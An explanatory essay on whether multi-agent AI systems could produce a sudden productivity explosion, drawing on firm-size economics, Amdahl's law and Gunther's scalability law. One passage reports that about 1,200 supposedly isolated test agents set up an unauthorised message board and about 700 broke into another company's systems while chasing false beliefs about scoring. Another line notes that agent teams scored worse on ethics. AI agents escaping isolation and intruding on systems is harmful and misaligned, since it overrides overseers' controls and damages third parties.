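# Could multi-agent AI systems cause a sudden explosion in productivity?

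## What the claim says and how it could be measured

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal in many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a web browser. A coding agent, for example, edits a file, runs a test, and uses any error message to edit again, until the test passes or the budget runs out. A multi-agent system is a group of agents that work on one task and exchange messages or share files. Engineers call a very large one a swarm. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI announced that 10,000 agents had worked together on one mathematical problem. Some engineers, forecasters and economists expect multi-agent systems, once their agents coordinate well, to raise output far beyond what one person gets from one coding agent, and some of them also expect the rise to be sudden.

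These agents are recent. According to *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025), OpenAI released its first, a browser-operating program called Operator, in January 2025 and its software agent Codex that May. The paper also describes OpenAI's five stages of AI progress. Stage three is an agent that can act for a user over several days, and stage five is an AI system that can function as a whole organisation. The productivity claim concerns progress from stage three to stage five.

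### One agent and many

Most of the examples come from software. An engineer who works with one coding agent describes a change, reads the agent's edit, accepts or corrects it, and asks for the next change. The software engineer Addy Osmani calls this "conducting" in *The future of agentic coding* (2026) and notes that it keeps the human busy nearly all the time the agent is running.

His example of the alternative is a new feature that requires changes to the visible part of a program, the server behind it and the tests. The engineer gives each of the three jobs to a different agent and leaves them to work. Each agent later submits a pull request (a set of proposed changes that waits for someone's approval). The engineer reviews and merges these, and perhaps sends the testing agent back to work because the other two changed something it relied on. Human effort now goes into writing good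 instructions and checking results. The hoped-for gain comes from the time in between, when the engineer is free to start more agents, though each added agent also increases the amount of checking.

Multi-agent systems differ in who may communicate with whom, and *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) sorts them on that basis:

- Independent copies each work without contact with the others, and a program combines their answers.
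- In a centralised system an orchestrator, which is the agent or program that splits a task, hands out the parts and combines the results, exchanges messages with workers who have no contact with one another.
- In a decentralised system the agents are peers, and any of them can message any other.
- Hybrids have an orchestrator and allow some messages between peers.

(Osmani uses "orchestrator" for the human engineer, which can confuse a reader who moves between the two literatures.)

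*The Code Agent Orchestra* (Osmani, 2026) gives an example of a hybrid, in which a three-agent team in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, adds a search function to a small web application. A lead agent writes a shared task list. The test-writing task is blocked at first because there is nothing to test yet. When the server agent finishes, it sends the exact format of a search request directly to the agent building the page, and the software unblocks the testing task.

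Using multiple agents is not worthwhile for its own sake. The working rule in *Practical Assessment of Agentic Systems in Acoustics* (2026) is that one agent is preferable to a group that does the job equally well.

### Three propositions in one

The claim combines three propositions: groups of agents outperform single agents, the gain appears in finished and useful output, and it arrives suddenly. Any of these could be true while the others are false.

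Whether groups outperform single agents depends heavily on the comparison. Groups are usually measured against a single-agent baseline, the result of one agent on the same task. But a hundred agents can use roughly a hundred times as much computation as one, so a group may win only because it used more. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) forecasts large gains from parallel agents, but attributes many of the gains so far to the extra tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) that groups use. An equal-compute comparison removes this advantage by giving both sides the same computing budget. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, for instance, holds the tasks, tools and computing budget constant across 260 configurations and varies only the model and the form of coordination. Osmani, a practitioner, made a similar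 comparison in a conference talk, asserting that three focused agents consistently beat one generalist working three times as long, a claim that an experiment could refute.

A stricter test compares a group with its own best member. Infobae's *Los equipos de agentes de IA logran más resultados que uno solo* (2026) covers two studies that used different baselines. Researchers from Anthropic and the MATS programme found that agent teams beat an individual agent on the business objective in all twelve of their simulated tasks, but scored worse on ethics in all twelve. Researchers at Emory and Stanford found that teams fell short of their most capable member even when the agents knew which one it was. These results are compatible, because a team may outperform an ordinary agent without making full use of its best member.

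Finished output also depends on verification, the job of checking that work is correct and wanted before anyone uses it. Osmani thinks a small team with dozens of agents might do work that once took a large group of programmers months, but he insists that verification has replaced writing code as the bottleneck. *Link* (Pike, 2026) quotes the designer Maggie Appleton, who expects faster coding to shift the pressure onto design, planning and the choice of what to build. Axios' *The bot population bomb* says productivity gains "will be elusive" and that swarms of agents are for now expensive and exhausting to run.

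Advocates offer two mechanisms for a sudden explosion in productivity. One is a coordination threshold, a point past which adding agents raises total output instead of getting in the way. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *How and when does AGI transform the economy?*, argue that such thresholds, as well as the skills of individual systems, trigger economic transformation. The programmer Steve Yegge told Software Engineering Daily (2026) that a single model release led to the launch of Gas Town, his system for running dozens of coding agents. In a later passage quoted by Willison (2026), he admits that he only ever used Gas Town to build itself. The other mechanism is a feedback loop, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems. Several heads of AI companies believe this has begun, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026).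 Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026), in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, describe a social version of this loop and expect the next "intelligence explosion" to come from societies of agents rather than from one model.

Skeptics raise different objections. The futurist Ramez Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, accepts that parallel agents finish many jobs sooner, but argues that they add little on harder problems and that the gains shrink very quickly as the number of agents grows. According to Mentat's *DeepMind argues against the singularity*, fourteen Google DeepMind researchers expect superintelligence to arrive through a cascade of breakthroughs rather than in one leap. One of them, Shane Legg, also co-wrote the essay on thresholds. The two views are compatible, since an economy could cross many thresholds one after another, and the combined effect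 might look fairly smooth.

A sudden rise in output would not by itself show that multi-agent systems caused it, because it could come from a better single agent. The economist Noah Smith, who republished Naam's essay on his blog, makes a similar point when he wonders how much the argument about swarms matters while the underlying models keep improving anyway.

### What counts as output

Productivity is output per unit of input, and the input is an hour of human labour unless otherwise stated. Most of the difficulty in measuring productivity comes from measuring output, because hours are comparatively easy to count.

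Suppose an engineer maintains a booking app at a small company. She works 40 hours a week at $100 an hour, and each agent uses $200 of computing a week. She uses one agent in one week and a hundred in another. These figures are invented but plausible.

| Measure | One agent | A hundred agents | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code written | 2,000 | 200,000 | 100 |
| Changes accepted into the app | 10 | 40 | 4 |
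| Versions released to customers | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Accepted changes per human hour | 0.25 | 1 | 4 |
| Accepted changes per $1,000 of wages and computing | 2.4 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| Sales to customers | $10,000 | $10,000 | 1 |

Depending on the measure, the same week of work is a hundredfold gain, a fourfold gain, no gain, or a loss of about 30 per cent. The line count rises a hundredfold only because there are a hundred agents. Accepted changes stop at 40 because she can't review any more. The app is still released once a week, and customers pay the same as before.

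Each measure can mislead. Axios points out that lines of code are usually meaningless as a measure, because the better program often has fewer of them, and that counting features means comparing unlike things. Counting releases can miss gains, since a version with 40 improvements may be worth much more than one with 10, yet each counts as one release. Output per human hour depends on how output is defined. The engineer's hourly output quadruples if measured in accepted changes but stays the same if measured in releases.

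Output per dollar depends on prices as well as on what the agents produce. If computing became ten times cheaper, the hundred-agent week would go from a loss to a gain of about 2.7 times, even though the same agents would be producing the same code.

The number of lines of code can be a poor measure of productivity. Google's agent teams translated a video decoder from C++ into Rust, a safer programming language, and produced about 170,000 lines, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Google зібрала ШІ-агентів у команди*. The first version ran four times slower than the original, which made it worse for most users despite the large line count. After the engineers gave the agents tools for finding the slow parts, the program ran 20 to 30 per cent faster than the original.

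Statisticians mainly use two measures of productivity for a whole economy. Labour productivity is output, adjusted for inflation, per hour worked. Total factor productivity is what remains of output growth after they subtract the contributions of labour and capital. A country that buys vast amounts of computing hardware to run swarms could raise its output per hour considerably while its total factor productivity hardly changes. In national totals, one company's gains can also be cancelled out by a rival's losses. If the booking app improves and draws its new customers from a rival, the company's sales rise but the country's may not. The totals also exclude some real gains, such as a better app at an unchanged price, unless statisticians manage to adjust the price for quality.

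### Jumps, growth and explosions

People who expect an explosion may have very different growth paths in mind. A level jump is a one-off rise in productivity, after which it grows at its old pace. A growth rise is a lasting increase in the yearly growth rate. Accelerating growth means that the rate keeps rising, as it would with a strong feedback loop. In the simplest version, the growth rate is proportional to the level of productivity, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before.

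In the table below, every path starts at 100, and the old trend is growth of 2 per cent a year. The level jump is an immediate doubling. The growth rise adds 3.8 percentage points to annual growth, and the accelerating path begins with growth of 2 per cent. The 3.8-point figure comes from simulations by RAND, an American policy research organisation, of an economy that embraces AI agents between 2025 and 2045. It refers to growth of the economy, not output per hour, so it is only illustrative here.

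| Years from the start | Old trend | Level jump | Growth rise | Accelerating growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 110 | 221 | 133 | 111 |
| 20 | 149 | 297 | 309 | 167 |
| 40 | 221 | 442 | 954 | 500 |
| 48 | 259 | 517 | 1,497 | 2,500 |

After five years the accelerating path looks almost the same as the old trend, although on paper it becomes infinite in year 50. Something would stop it before then. The level jump gives by far the largest gain at the start but ends up well behind both of the faster-growing paths. After twenty years it is almost equal to the growth rise, so a single before-and-after comparison at that point could not tell the two apart. Only repeated, dated measurements can show whether a gain was sudden.

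Past growth rates give some sense of scale. Output per hour in the United States has grown by roughly 2 per cent a year over the long run. It grew by closer to 3 per cent a year from the late 1940s to the early 1970s, and again for about a decade after 1995, as computers and the internet spread. At 3 per cent, output per hour doubles in a little under 25 years. In Japan, while the country was catching up with richer ones after the Second World War, it grew by roughly 7 or 8 per cent a year, enough to double in about a decade.

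Productivity can rise very quickly in one trade while barely growing in the economy as a whole. By the usual estimates, spinning a hundred pounds of cotton took some 50,000 hours by hand in the eighteenth century and about 300 hours on the powered machines of the 1790s. Despite this more than hundredfold gain, output per worker in Britain grew by well under 1 per cent a year in those decades, because most people did not spin cotton.

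Given this record, it is reasonable to call a rise in a whole economy's productivity an explosion if output per human hour doubles within five years. That is about 15 per cent a year, some seven times the long-run American rate and about twice Japan's pace in its best decades. Even if all of RAND's extra growth went into output per hour, the rise would be historic for a rich country but far below this threshold. For a single trade such as software the threshold should be higher, perhaps a tenfold rise within two years in the amount of working, wanted software produced per human hour. A rise in lines of code alone would not count. Both thresholds are judgements, and someone could defend a doubling in seven years or a fivefold rise. A one-time jump in productivity could meet either threshold, so an explosion in this sense does not require growth that keeps accelerating.

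## Theory: how coordination among agents could produce a jump

Several mechanisms could let a group of agents produce more than a single agent can. Most of them would raise output steadily as people run more agents. A jump requires a change in how output grows with group size, and whether to expect one depends on how well agents coordinate.

### What a group can do that one agent cannot

The simplest advantage of AI agents is that anyone can copy them for the price of the computation. A company can add a hundred agents by renting more computing, but to add a hundred good programmers it has to find them, and wages rise if its rivals want them too. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, treat this as a basic economic difference between people and AI. Skilled people are in fixed supply and can earn a premium for being scarce, whereas competition among copies removes any such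 premium. (The paper is the technical companion to their essay on coordination thresholds, *The Economics of Intelligence*.) Copying could raise output per human hour a great deal, but it involves no threshold, because a hundred agents on separate jobs do a hundred times the work of one for a hundred times the computing bill.

Parallel work also saves time. Anson Ho and Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI give the example of Claude Research, an Anthropic product in which a lead agent sends other agents to research different parts of a question. According to Anthropic, searching in parallel cut the time for complex questions by up to 90 per cent. Computing costs may not fall, since ten agents working for an hour use about as much computing as one agent working for ten hours. But speed is still valuable to AI companies, because a developer who gets a test result in hours instead of days can try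 more ideas. This links parallel agents to the feedback loop in AI research. Amdahl's law gives an upper limit on the time saved, based on the parallelisable share of a job, which is the part that several workers can do at once.

A group can also make good use of more text than one agent can. Every model has a context window, which limits how much text it can consider at once, and models perform worse when a long window fills up with similar pieces of code. If one agent does a job with five independent parts in order, it still has everything it read for the first four in its context when it starts the fifth, and the computer has to keep all of that in memory. If five agents split the job, each needs only the text for its own part. Claude Research did 90.2 per cent better than a single agent on Anthropic's internal research test, but it used 3.75 times as many tokens, so the comparison was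 not at equal compute.

Finally, agents can specialise and check one another. Qi, Qu and colleagues, in *Economy of Minds*, built an artificial market with no orchestrator, where agents bid virtual money for the chance to act, then earn or lose it depending on what they contribute. According to the Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds*, the agents gradually developed specialised roles, and the researchers tried the system on mathematics, finance, scientific research and hardware design. Bratton and colleagues point to much older precedents, including the evolution of multicellular life.

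Having a second agent check the first one's work can reduce errors, but only if the second isn't prone to the same mistakes. If the first agent gets one piece of work in ten wrong, and the second misses one in ten of those mistakes, only one piece in a hundred goes out with a mistake.

### Coordination as a skill that models learn

In 2025 many multi-agent systems relied on instructions that engineers had written by hand. Anthropic's prompts for Claude Research gave some agents fixed roles, such as finding citations, and specified how many agents to start. Ho and Denain of Epoch AI argue that training will make such instructions unnecessary, just as it did with "let's think step by step", a phrase users of earlier models had to write to get good reasoning. AI companies already use huge amounts of computing for training and can use some of it to let agents practise together by trial and error.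 The agents would learn to avoid interfering with each other when they edit the same files, and to stop launching fifty helpers for a simple task.

The second part of their argument is that agents have better information than engineers. An engineer writes a team structure before knowing what the task will be. An agent in the middle of the task knows much more about how many helpers it needs, how to divide the work and what to do when two helpers make conflicting changes. So a trained system should also be useful in situations that its designers never thought of.

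The size of any jump from coordination depends on how many tasks can be divided into parts that need little shared context. Ho and Denain believe most economically important tasks can be divided this way, but they call the fraction an open problem.

Training agents to cooperate was still difficult a year later. Imas and colleagues cite a September 2026 interview in which Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, said that multi-agent training easily gets stuck with the agents working independently. He attributed less than 10 per cent of recent frontier breakthroughs to coordination among agents, and the rest to single agents that can work for a long time.

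This difficulty could make progress uneven. If agents that cooperate clumsily do worse than agents working alone, training has no gradual route from working alone to dividing the work well. A method that solved this problem might then produce a large improvement in a single model release. This is conjecture, but it is one of the better reasons to expect a jump.

Cooperation may also improve without any special training. An agent in a group has to plan work for others, check what they hand in, notice when one drifts off task, and merge the results. A model that is better at working alone will probably be better at these things too. Each new model would then make every member of a group more productive and also reduce the work lost to poor coordination, so groups would improve faster than the models inside them.

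It is unclear whether ten agents can currently handle a task ten times as hard as one agent can, or fall well short of that. The argument for a jump is that groups that now accomplish less than their members would separately should come to accomplish more, at first because the agents communicate more reliably and later because they learn to specialise. But a better model can also do more alone, so a group may add less.

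### How a threshold can arise

A toy calculation with invented numbers shows how reducing the work needed for coordination could produce a threshold. Suppose each agent produces 1 unit of work, and coordinating a group of N agents takes 0.01 × N² units. Net output is then N − 0.01N², which peaks at 25 units with 50 agents and falls to zero with 100.

A cost of this shape is plausible when every agent has to keep up with every other. Fifty agents form 1,225 pairs and a hundred form 4,950, so doubling the group roughly quadruples the number of connections. If the agents instead report to an orchestrator, the number of connections grows only in proportion to N. With a proportional cost of, say, 0.2 units per agent, net output is 0.8N and there is no peak. (This assumes that the orchestrator, or the person reviewing its work, never gets overloaded.)

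| Agents | Net output if the cost is 0.01N² | If it is 0.005N² | If it is 0.2N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9.5 | 8 |
| 50 | 25 | 37.5 | 40 |
| 100 | 0 | 50 | 80 |
| 200 | −200 | 0 | 160 |

Someone who only tried groups of 100 agents would see something like a jump in output as coordination improved. When coordinating N agents uses up 0.01N² units of output, the group's net output is zero. At 0.0099N² it is 1, about the same as a single agent's, and at 0.0098N² it is 2, so a further 1 per cent fall in the coordination loss doubles the group's net output. If the group size could be chosen freely, halving the loss from 0.01N² to 0.005N² would gradually raise the best possible net output from 25 to 50.

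The same formula shows why groups might improve faster than their members. If a better model doubles what each agent produces and the output lost to coordination stays at 0.01N², the peak rises from 25 to 100. If the model also halves that loss to 0.005N², the peak rises to 200, eight times the original.

Changing how fast the output lost to coordination grows with the number of agents, N, has a still larger effect. If the loss grows with N to the power 1.5 instead of 2, the best group has about 4,400 agents and a net output of nearly 1,500. Net output per agent falls from a half to a third, so the buyer gets a far bigger result from one project but less for each dollar of computing. The toy model applies only to work that agents must do together. Fifty agents on fifty unrelated jobs would produce 49.5 units, almost twice as much as the best team when the exponent is 2.

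### A model of firms that employ people and AI

Economists have a much older version of the question about group size. Ronald Coase asked in 1937 why there are many firms instead of one giant firm that employs everyone. The economist David Friedman, in *Ronald Coase, Abba Lerner, and the Calculation Controversy*, describes a firm as a miniature socialist economy that plans internally and trades with the outside world. Planning gets harder as the firm grows. His *Postscript to Coase* adds that trading in a market gets cheaper as the number of buyers and sellers rises. A firm stops growing at about the point where buying something is cheaper than organising another employee to make it.

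Imas and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, ask what happens to this limit when some of the workers are AI agents. They separate competence, meaning skill at particular tasks, from coordination, meaning the ability to work well with others. In their main example, a firm with m workers has

output per worker = L × e^(1.75m/(1+m)) × (1+m)^(k−1)

where L is the firm's competence and k is the average coordination ability of its workers. The middle factor is the gain from dividing up the work. It rises quickly in small firms and levels off at about 5.75. The last factor is the net effect of having more colleagues, who contribute useful work but also take up attention. If k is below 1 this factor shrinks as the firm grows, and output per worker peaks at a best size of 1.75/(1−k) − 1. If k is above 1, output per worker keeps rising with the size of the firm. The threshold is at k = 1, and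 the authors call an AI system above it supercooperative.

Competence doesn't appear in the formula for the best firm size. Doubling everyone's skill doubles output but leaves the best size unchanged, whereas better coordination makes a bigger firm worthwhile.

The example economy has fourteen people. Six coders score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, six writers score the reverse, and all twelve have a coordination ability of 0.75. Two coordinators score only 1 at both tasks but have a coordination ability of 0.97. A firm's competence is the harmonic mean of its average skills, a type of average that stays low if either skill is low. A coder or writer working alone therefore has a competence of 1.8, while a firm with equal numbers of each averages 5 at both skills and has a competence of 5. This effect, called mosaic intelligence, allows a team of people to beat an AI system that beats each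 of them separately.

新智元's *0裁员，专家工资先降30%！DeepMind联创推演AI第一刀* (2026), a Chinese press report, describes an experiment behind this idea. The team tested 100 people in mathematics, verbal reasoning, science, pattern recognition, culture and economics. A person's score in one area barely predicted their score in another, and pairs with complementary strengths did 32 per cent better than random pairs. The result fits the assumption that people's strengths differ, but it concerns pairs of people, so it doesn't show how groups of AI agents scale.

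Coordinators matter because they help everyone else get more done. This is why a coordinator who would earn 0.70 working alone, in the model's units, earns 2.41 in a firm with six specialists.

The paper then adds AI copies that anyone can rent at a fixed price. There are two markets, a large one where the price stays the same however much is supplied and a niche one where the price falls as supply grows. The paper considers four regimes, beginning with a minimal version of AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system with abilities about as broad as a person's).

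| Regime | What the AI can do | Typical AI firm | What happens to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal AGI | Matches the average person's competence and coordination | About seven copies | All 14 keep their jobs, but specialists' pay falls from 4.15 to 2.90 and coordinators' from 2.41 to 1.30 |
| Supercompetent AI | Beats every person at both tasks, with coordination unchanged | About seven copies | Coordinators earn 0.48 and specialists 0.39 |
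| Supercooperative AI | Has coordination above 1, but doesn't beat the best people at every task | One giant firm in the large market | Specialists keep working, while some coordinators lose their jobs |
| Superintelligence | Beats every person at everything and has coordination above 1 | One giant firm in the large market | Specialists work in the niche market, and coordinators are unemployed |

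The second row is the most surprising, because AI becomes better than every person at every task, yet the typical AI firm still has only about seven copies. This could help explain why impressive test results have so far had modest economic effects. In the first row, wages fall but nobody loses a job. In a note on the work, Imas concludes that AI will probably affect wages before it affects employment or market structure.

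Firms can both shrink and grow as AI improves. While AI improves mainly in competence, firms may shrink, because a manager with agents needs fewer colleagues. Past the threshold, a giant AI firm takes over the large market. As coordination improves further, that firm needs fewer agents to make everything buyers want, so it shrinks.

Growth can also reinforce itself before the threshold. Coordination is worth more in a big firm than in a small one, so if AI agents coordinate better than people, a growing firm has a reason to replace people with agents. This raises the firm's average coordination and makes further growth worthwhile. If people still coordinate better, replacing them lowers the average and slows growth.

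To study how people lose their jobs, Imas and colleagues raise one number in their model, the amount a person can earn outside these firms. They compare two paths. In the first, people and AI agents work in the same firm, and AI slowly gets better at the tasks. The number of specialists the firm employs falls smoothly from 4.58 to zero (the model allows fractions of a person). In the second, people and AI agents work in separate firms, and AI gets better at coordinating. When coordination reaches about 0.85, AI firms can produce more cheaply than human firms, and the number of employed specialists drops from twelve to zero at once.

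That collapse happens well below the threshold of 1, and it needn't involve much extra output, since the two kinds of firm have the same costs at the moment of the switch. Output per human hour in the industry would still rise sharply, because the industry would employ hardly any people. The effect on national productivity would depend on what the displaced workers did next. A statistician who saw only the industry's figures might report a productivity explosion even though buyers were getting roughly the same goods as before.

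The authors stress that their model's scenarios are not empirical forecasts. They call their formula a little "ad hoc" and describe supercooperativeness as a stylised mathematical property. They write that in practice, regulation, competition among AI providers, limited capacity and rigid supply contracts would probably prevent a single firm from taking over.

### How sudden the change would be

The formula implies that crossing the threshold changes the size of firms much more than it changes productivity. The table below shows the formula's results for different values of k, with competence fixed at 1.

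| Coordination (k) | Best number of workers | Output per worker |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 | 2.8 |
| 0.90 | 16.5 | 3.9 |
| 0.95 | 34 | 4.6 |
| 0.99 | 174 | 5.4 |
| 1.01 | No limit | 6.6 with a million workers |
| 1.10 | No limit | 22.9 with a million workers |

As coordination (k) rises from 0.75 to 0.99, the best firm becomes 29 times as large, but output per worker only doubles. Going from 0.99 to 1.01 removes the limit on the best firm's size, which was 174 copies, but even a firm of a million copies produces only about 22 per cent more per copy. Output per copy has no upper bound above the threshold, but doubling it at k = 1.01 takes about 10^30 times as many copies. At k = 1.10 it takes about a thousand times as many, which is at least imaginable. A productivity explosion of this kind therefore requires coordination to go well past the threshold. A gradual improvement in k would raise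 output fairly gradually, even as the structure of the market changed abruptly.

The word "sudden" also has a special meaning in this model, where it describes a large change over a small increase in AI ability rather than over a short time. Employment can drop sharply at a coordination level of 0.85, but people would experience this as sudden only if AI passed that level quickly and firms reorganised soon afterwards. If coordination took five years to rise from 0.84 to 0.86, or if customers were slow to change suppliers, employment would fall more gradually.

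The assumptions about the market matter too. The giant firm appears when buyers will take any quantity at an unchanged price. In one example, wages fall sharply in an infinitely large market, but the authors note that this does not establish a jump in a finite one. They also assume that the price of renting a copy stays constant, however many copies firms rent. In reality, a firm that wanted millions more copies might push up the price of chips and electricity, which would raise its costs as it grew.

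As well as making it cheaper to manage work inside a firm, AI agents could lower the other cost in Coase's comparison, that of finding suppliers, bargaining and writing contracts. Imas and colleagues mention an earlier paper by Shahidi and others that explores this possibility, but their own model only covers coordination inside firms. If both costs fell at the same rate, agents might work in huge networks of small firms instead of one giant firm, and total output could still rise a lot.

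Copies of one AI model tend to have the same strengths and weaknesses. In the theoretical model, all AI agents have identical abilities, so adding copies never fills a skill gap the way adding a writer to a group of coders does. This similarity also weakens the case for mutual checking. If the second agent misses every mistake the first one makes, the error rate stays at one in ten instead of falling to one in a hundred. Using several different AI models would help, but it would lose some of the advantages of identical agents.

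Those advantages are the main reason to think that AI could pass the threshold. Human firms run into trouble because attention is limited, people lose information when they pass work on, and employees have their own careers to think about. Imas and colleagues argue that copies need not have these problems, since they share the same internal representations, can hand over their complete working state and can pursue a common objective. All three points are reasonable, but the second has a limit. A copy that receives everything a hundred colleagues know soon fills its context window, and one that receives summaries instead loses information much as people do.

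A common objective isn't guaranteed either. The paper cites the cybersecurity tests of July 2026, in which about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents set up an unauthorised message board and about 700 of them broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. The agents shared false beliefs about how the test would score them, and they cooperated on a large scale, but not on their assigned tasks.

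Current systems appear to be well below the threshold. In the model, a large firm's total output grows roughly in proportion to the number of workers raised to the power k. Imas and colleagues cite early estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord that put k between 0.48 and 0.68 for present-day groups of agents. At those values, ten times as many agents produce only three to five times as much. Experiments have also measured large coordination losses. Imas and colleagues add that Ord's estimates probably understate the economic value of groups because they leave out the time groups save.

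Nobody knows whether that exponent is rising, or how quickly. Imas and colleagues propose measuring it by running more and more identical agents, each with a fixed amount of computing, and repeating the test on every new generation of models. They consider this more informative than testing single agents, because an economy close to the threshold could reorganise after an improvement too small for any existing benchmark to detect.

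## Theory: what limits the gain from adding agents

In the firm model of Imas and colleagues, output per worker has no upper limit once coordination is good enough, partly because their formula leaves out steps that only one worker can do at a time. Most real jobs include such steps. For example, somebody has to settle the design of a program before others can build its parts, and then fit the parts together at the end.

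### Steps that only one agent can do

In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl described how such steps limit computers with many processors. (According to *Scalability in Computing and Robotics* (2020), the equation now known as Amdahl's law came later and doesn't appear in his original paper.) To derive it for agents, suppose one agent needs a time T for a job. A share p of the work is parallelisable, and the remaining share, 1 − p, is serial, meaning that extra agents can't speed it up. With N agents the serial part still takes (1 − p)T, while the parallelisable part takes pT/N. The speed-up S is the old time divided by the new one, and T cancels out:

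S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

A ten-hour job with one hour of serial work has p = 0.9. A thousand agents finish the other nine hours of work in 32 seconds. The job still takes an hour and 32 seconds, a speed-up of 9.9, and even an unlimited number of agents could only raise the speed-up to 10.

| Parallelisable share | 10 agents | 100 agents | 1,000 agents | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
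| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 91 | 500 | 1,000 |

When 90 per cent of a job can be divided among agents (p = 0.9), going from 100 agents to 1,000 makes the job only 8 per cent faster. If someone finds a way to divide 99 per cent of the same job, 1,000 agents would finish it about nine times faster than before. A sudden gain is therefore possible under Amdahl's law, but it would have to come from a new way of dividing the work.

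The law assumes that the job stays the same size. John Gustafson objected in 1988 that people with more processors usually take on bigger problems. If the parallelisable work grows with the number of agents and the serial part doesn't grow, a thousand agents can do about 900 times as much as one in the same time. Searching a thousand programs for security flaws, instead of one, might come close to this. But the bigger job has to be worth more, and the serial part has to stay small. Writing a design may take an hour however many agents carry it out, but a person usually needs longer to check more work.

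### Communication and queues

Amdahl's law limits the gain from adding agents, but under it an extra agent never makes things worse. Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of an operating system at IBM, argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later, a rule now called Brooks's law. New people need time to learn the project, and their colleagues have to stop work to teach them. They also add lines of communication. A group of N people contains N(N − 1)/2 pairs who can talk to each other, which is close to half of N squared for large groups.

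Brooks himself called the rule an oversimplification, and only part of it carries over to agents. An agent can read a large program in minutes without taking up a colleague's time, although every new agent has to read it again. The number of pairs grows the same way for agents as for people. In *The Mythical Agent-Month*, Nielsen quotes the programmer Jason Gorman on a claim that six people with AI could deliver more than a team of 26. Gorman would have expected the same without AI. Six people form 15 pairs and 26 people form 325, so this comparison can't show how much of the gain came from the AI and how much from the smaller team.

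Neil Gunther, a specialist in computer performance, put queueing and communication into one formula, which he calls the universal scalability law:

C(N) = N / (1 + a(N − 1) + bN(N − 1))

C(N) is the output of N workers as a multiple of one worker's output. The constant a measures the time lost waiting for something only one worker can use at a time. The constant b measures the time spent keeping every pair of workers consistent. If both are zero, a hundred workers produce a hundred times as much as one. If only b is zero, the formula becomes Amdahl's law, with a as the serial share.

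*Getting in the Zone for Successful Scalability* (2008) gives examples from computing. Parallel text searches don't have to wait for each other or reconcile data. Tasks that lock a shared resource have to wait their turn, and a cluster of machines that hold different versions of the same data has to spend time reconciling them. For agents, the equivalents might be reading separate documents, waiting to edit the same file, and building on another agent's work that has since changed.

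*A General Theory of Computational Scalability Based on Rational Functions* (Gunther, 2008) derives the formula from a workshop with many machines and one repairer. Each machine runs until it breaks down, then waits its turn for repair. A software engineer who approves the work of many agents is in the repairer's position. Suppose each agent works for 57 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of the engineer's time for approval. The constant a is the engineer's share of that hour, 0.05. One agent finishes one change an hour, and the engineer can approve at most 20, so no number of agents can produce more than 20 times as much as one.

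Suppose each approval takes 3.6 seconds longer for every other agent in the group, because the engineer has to check the change against that agent's work. Then b is 0.001, and output peaks with 31 agents, at about 9 times the output of one. The peak is where N equals the square root of (1 − a)/b. The table shows output on either side of the peak, and what changes if better coordination cuts b to a hundredth of its value.

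| Agents | Output with b = 0.001 | With b = 0.00001 | With b = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.5 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| 31 | 9.0 | 12.4 | 12.4 |
| 100 | 6.3 | 16.5 | 16.8 |
| 308 | 2.8 | 17.8 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.95 | 16.4 | 19.6 |

At the higher value of b, a thousand agents produce less than one agent alone. As in the earlier toy calculation, better coordination looks like a jump only if the group is kept too large. It raises the output of a thousand agents 17-fold, but roughly doubles output at the best group size, from 9 to 17.8. Even perfect consistency between agents could then add only 12 per cent more, because the queue for the engineer now limits output.

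This seriously weakens the claim that better coordination alone will bring a jump, because large gains need both constants to fall. Cutting *a* to a tenth of its value while *b* stays at 0.001 raises the peak from 9 to about 15. Also cutting *b* to a hundredth of its value raises the peak to about 88. Better coordination could also lower *a*, for example if agents learned to divide a program so that they rarely needed the same file, but it wouldn't shorten the three minutes a person takes to decide whether to accept a change.

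The constants here are invented, and Gunther's formula was made for computers, so only experiments can show how well it describes agents. Experiments with very large groups would be especially useful, because a user who starts a thousand agents may well end up beyond the peak, and *Scalability in Computing and Robotics* notes that researchers other than Gunther have largely ignored what happens there.

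### Human attention as the limit

Three minutes is optimistic for a complicated change. If the engineer needs fifteen minutes, she can approve four changes an hour, and with agents that take about an hour per change, a fifth or sixth agent mostly lengthens the queue. Hiring a second engineer could double the company's output, but it would also double its human hours. Output per human hour cannot exceed one hour divided by the human time each accepted change requires. A tenfold rise in output per human hour therefore requires a 90 per cent cut in human time per change, however many agents the company runs.

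Osmani (2026), in *The Orchestration Tax is You*, applies Amdahl's law to his own work in a similar way. The serial part is the judgement needed to steer agents and merge what they write. He calls the gap between what agents produce and what their user can merge the "orchestration tax", a phrase he borrows from Richard Seroter. He adds that switching between agents takes more time as their number grows, because a user returning to an agent must spend minutes rebuilding a mental picture of its task, and never quite succeeds.

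Osmani advises running only as many agents as one can properly review, which for most people is a low single-digit number. He also recommends that agents use passing tests or screenshots to show that the routine 80 per cent of their work is correct, so that the person can concentrate on the rest. If this cut reviewing time by 80 per cent, the engineer's fifteen minutes would become three, and the limit on her output would rise fivefold. A hundredfold rise would require machines to do 99 per cent of the reviewing. Osmani is reporting experience rather than measurements, and he admits that running many agents feels very productive even when it produces little finished code.

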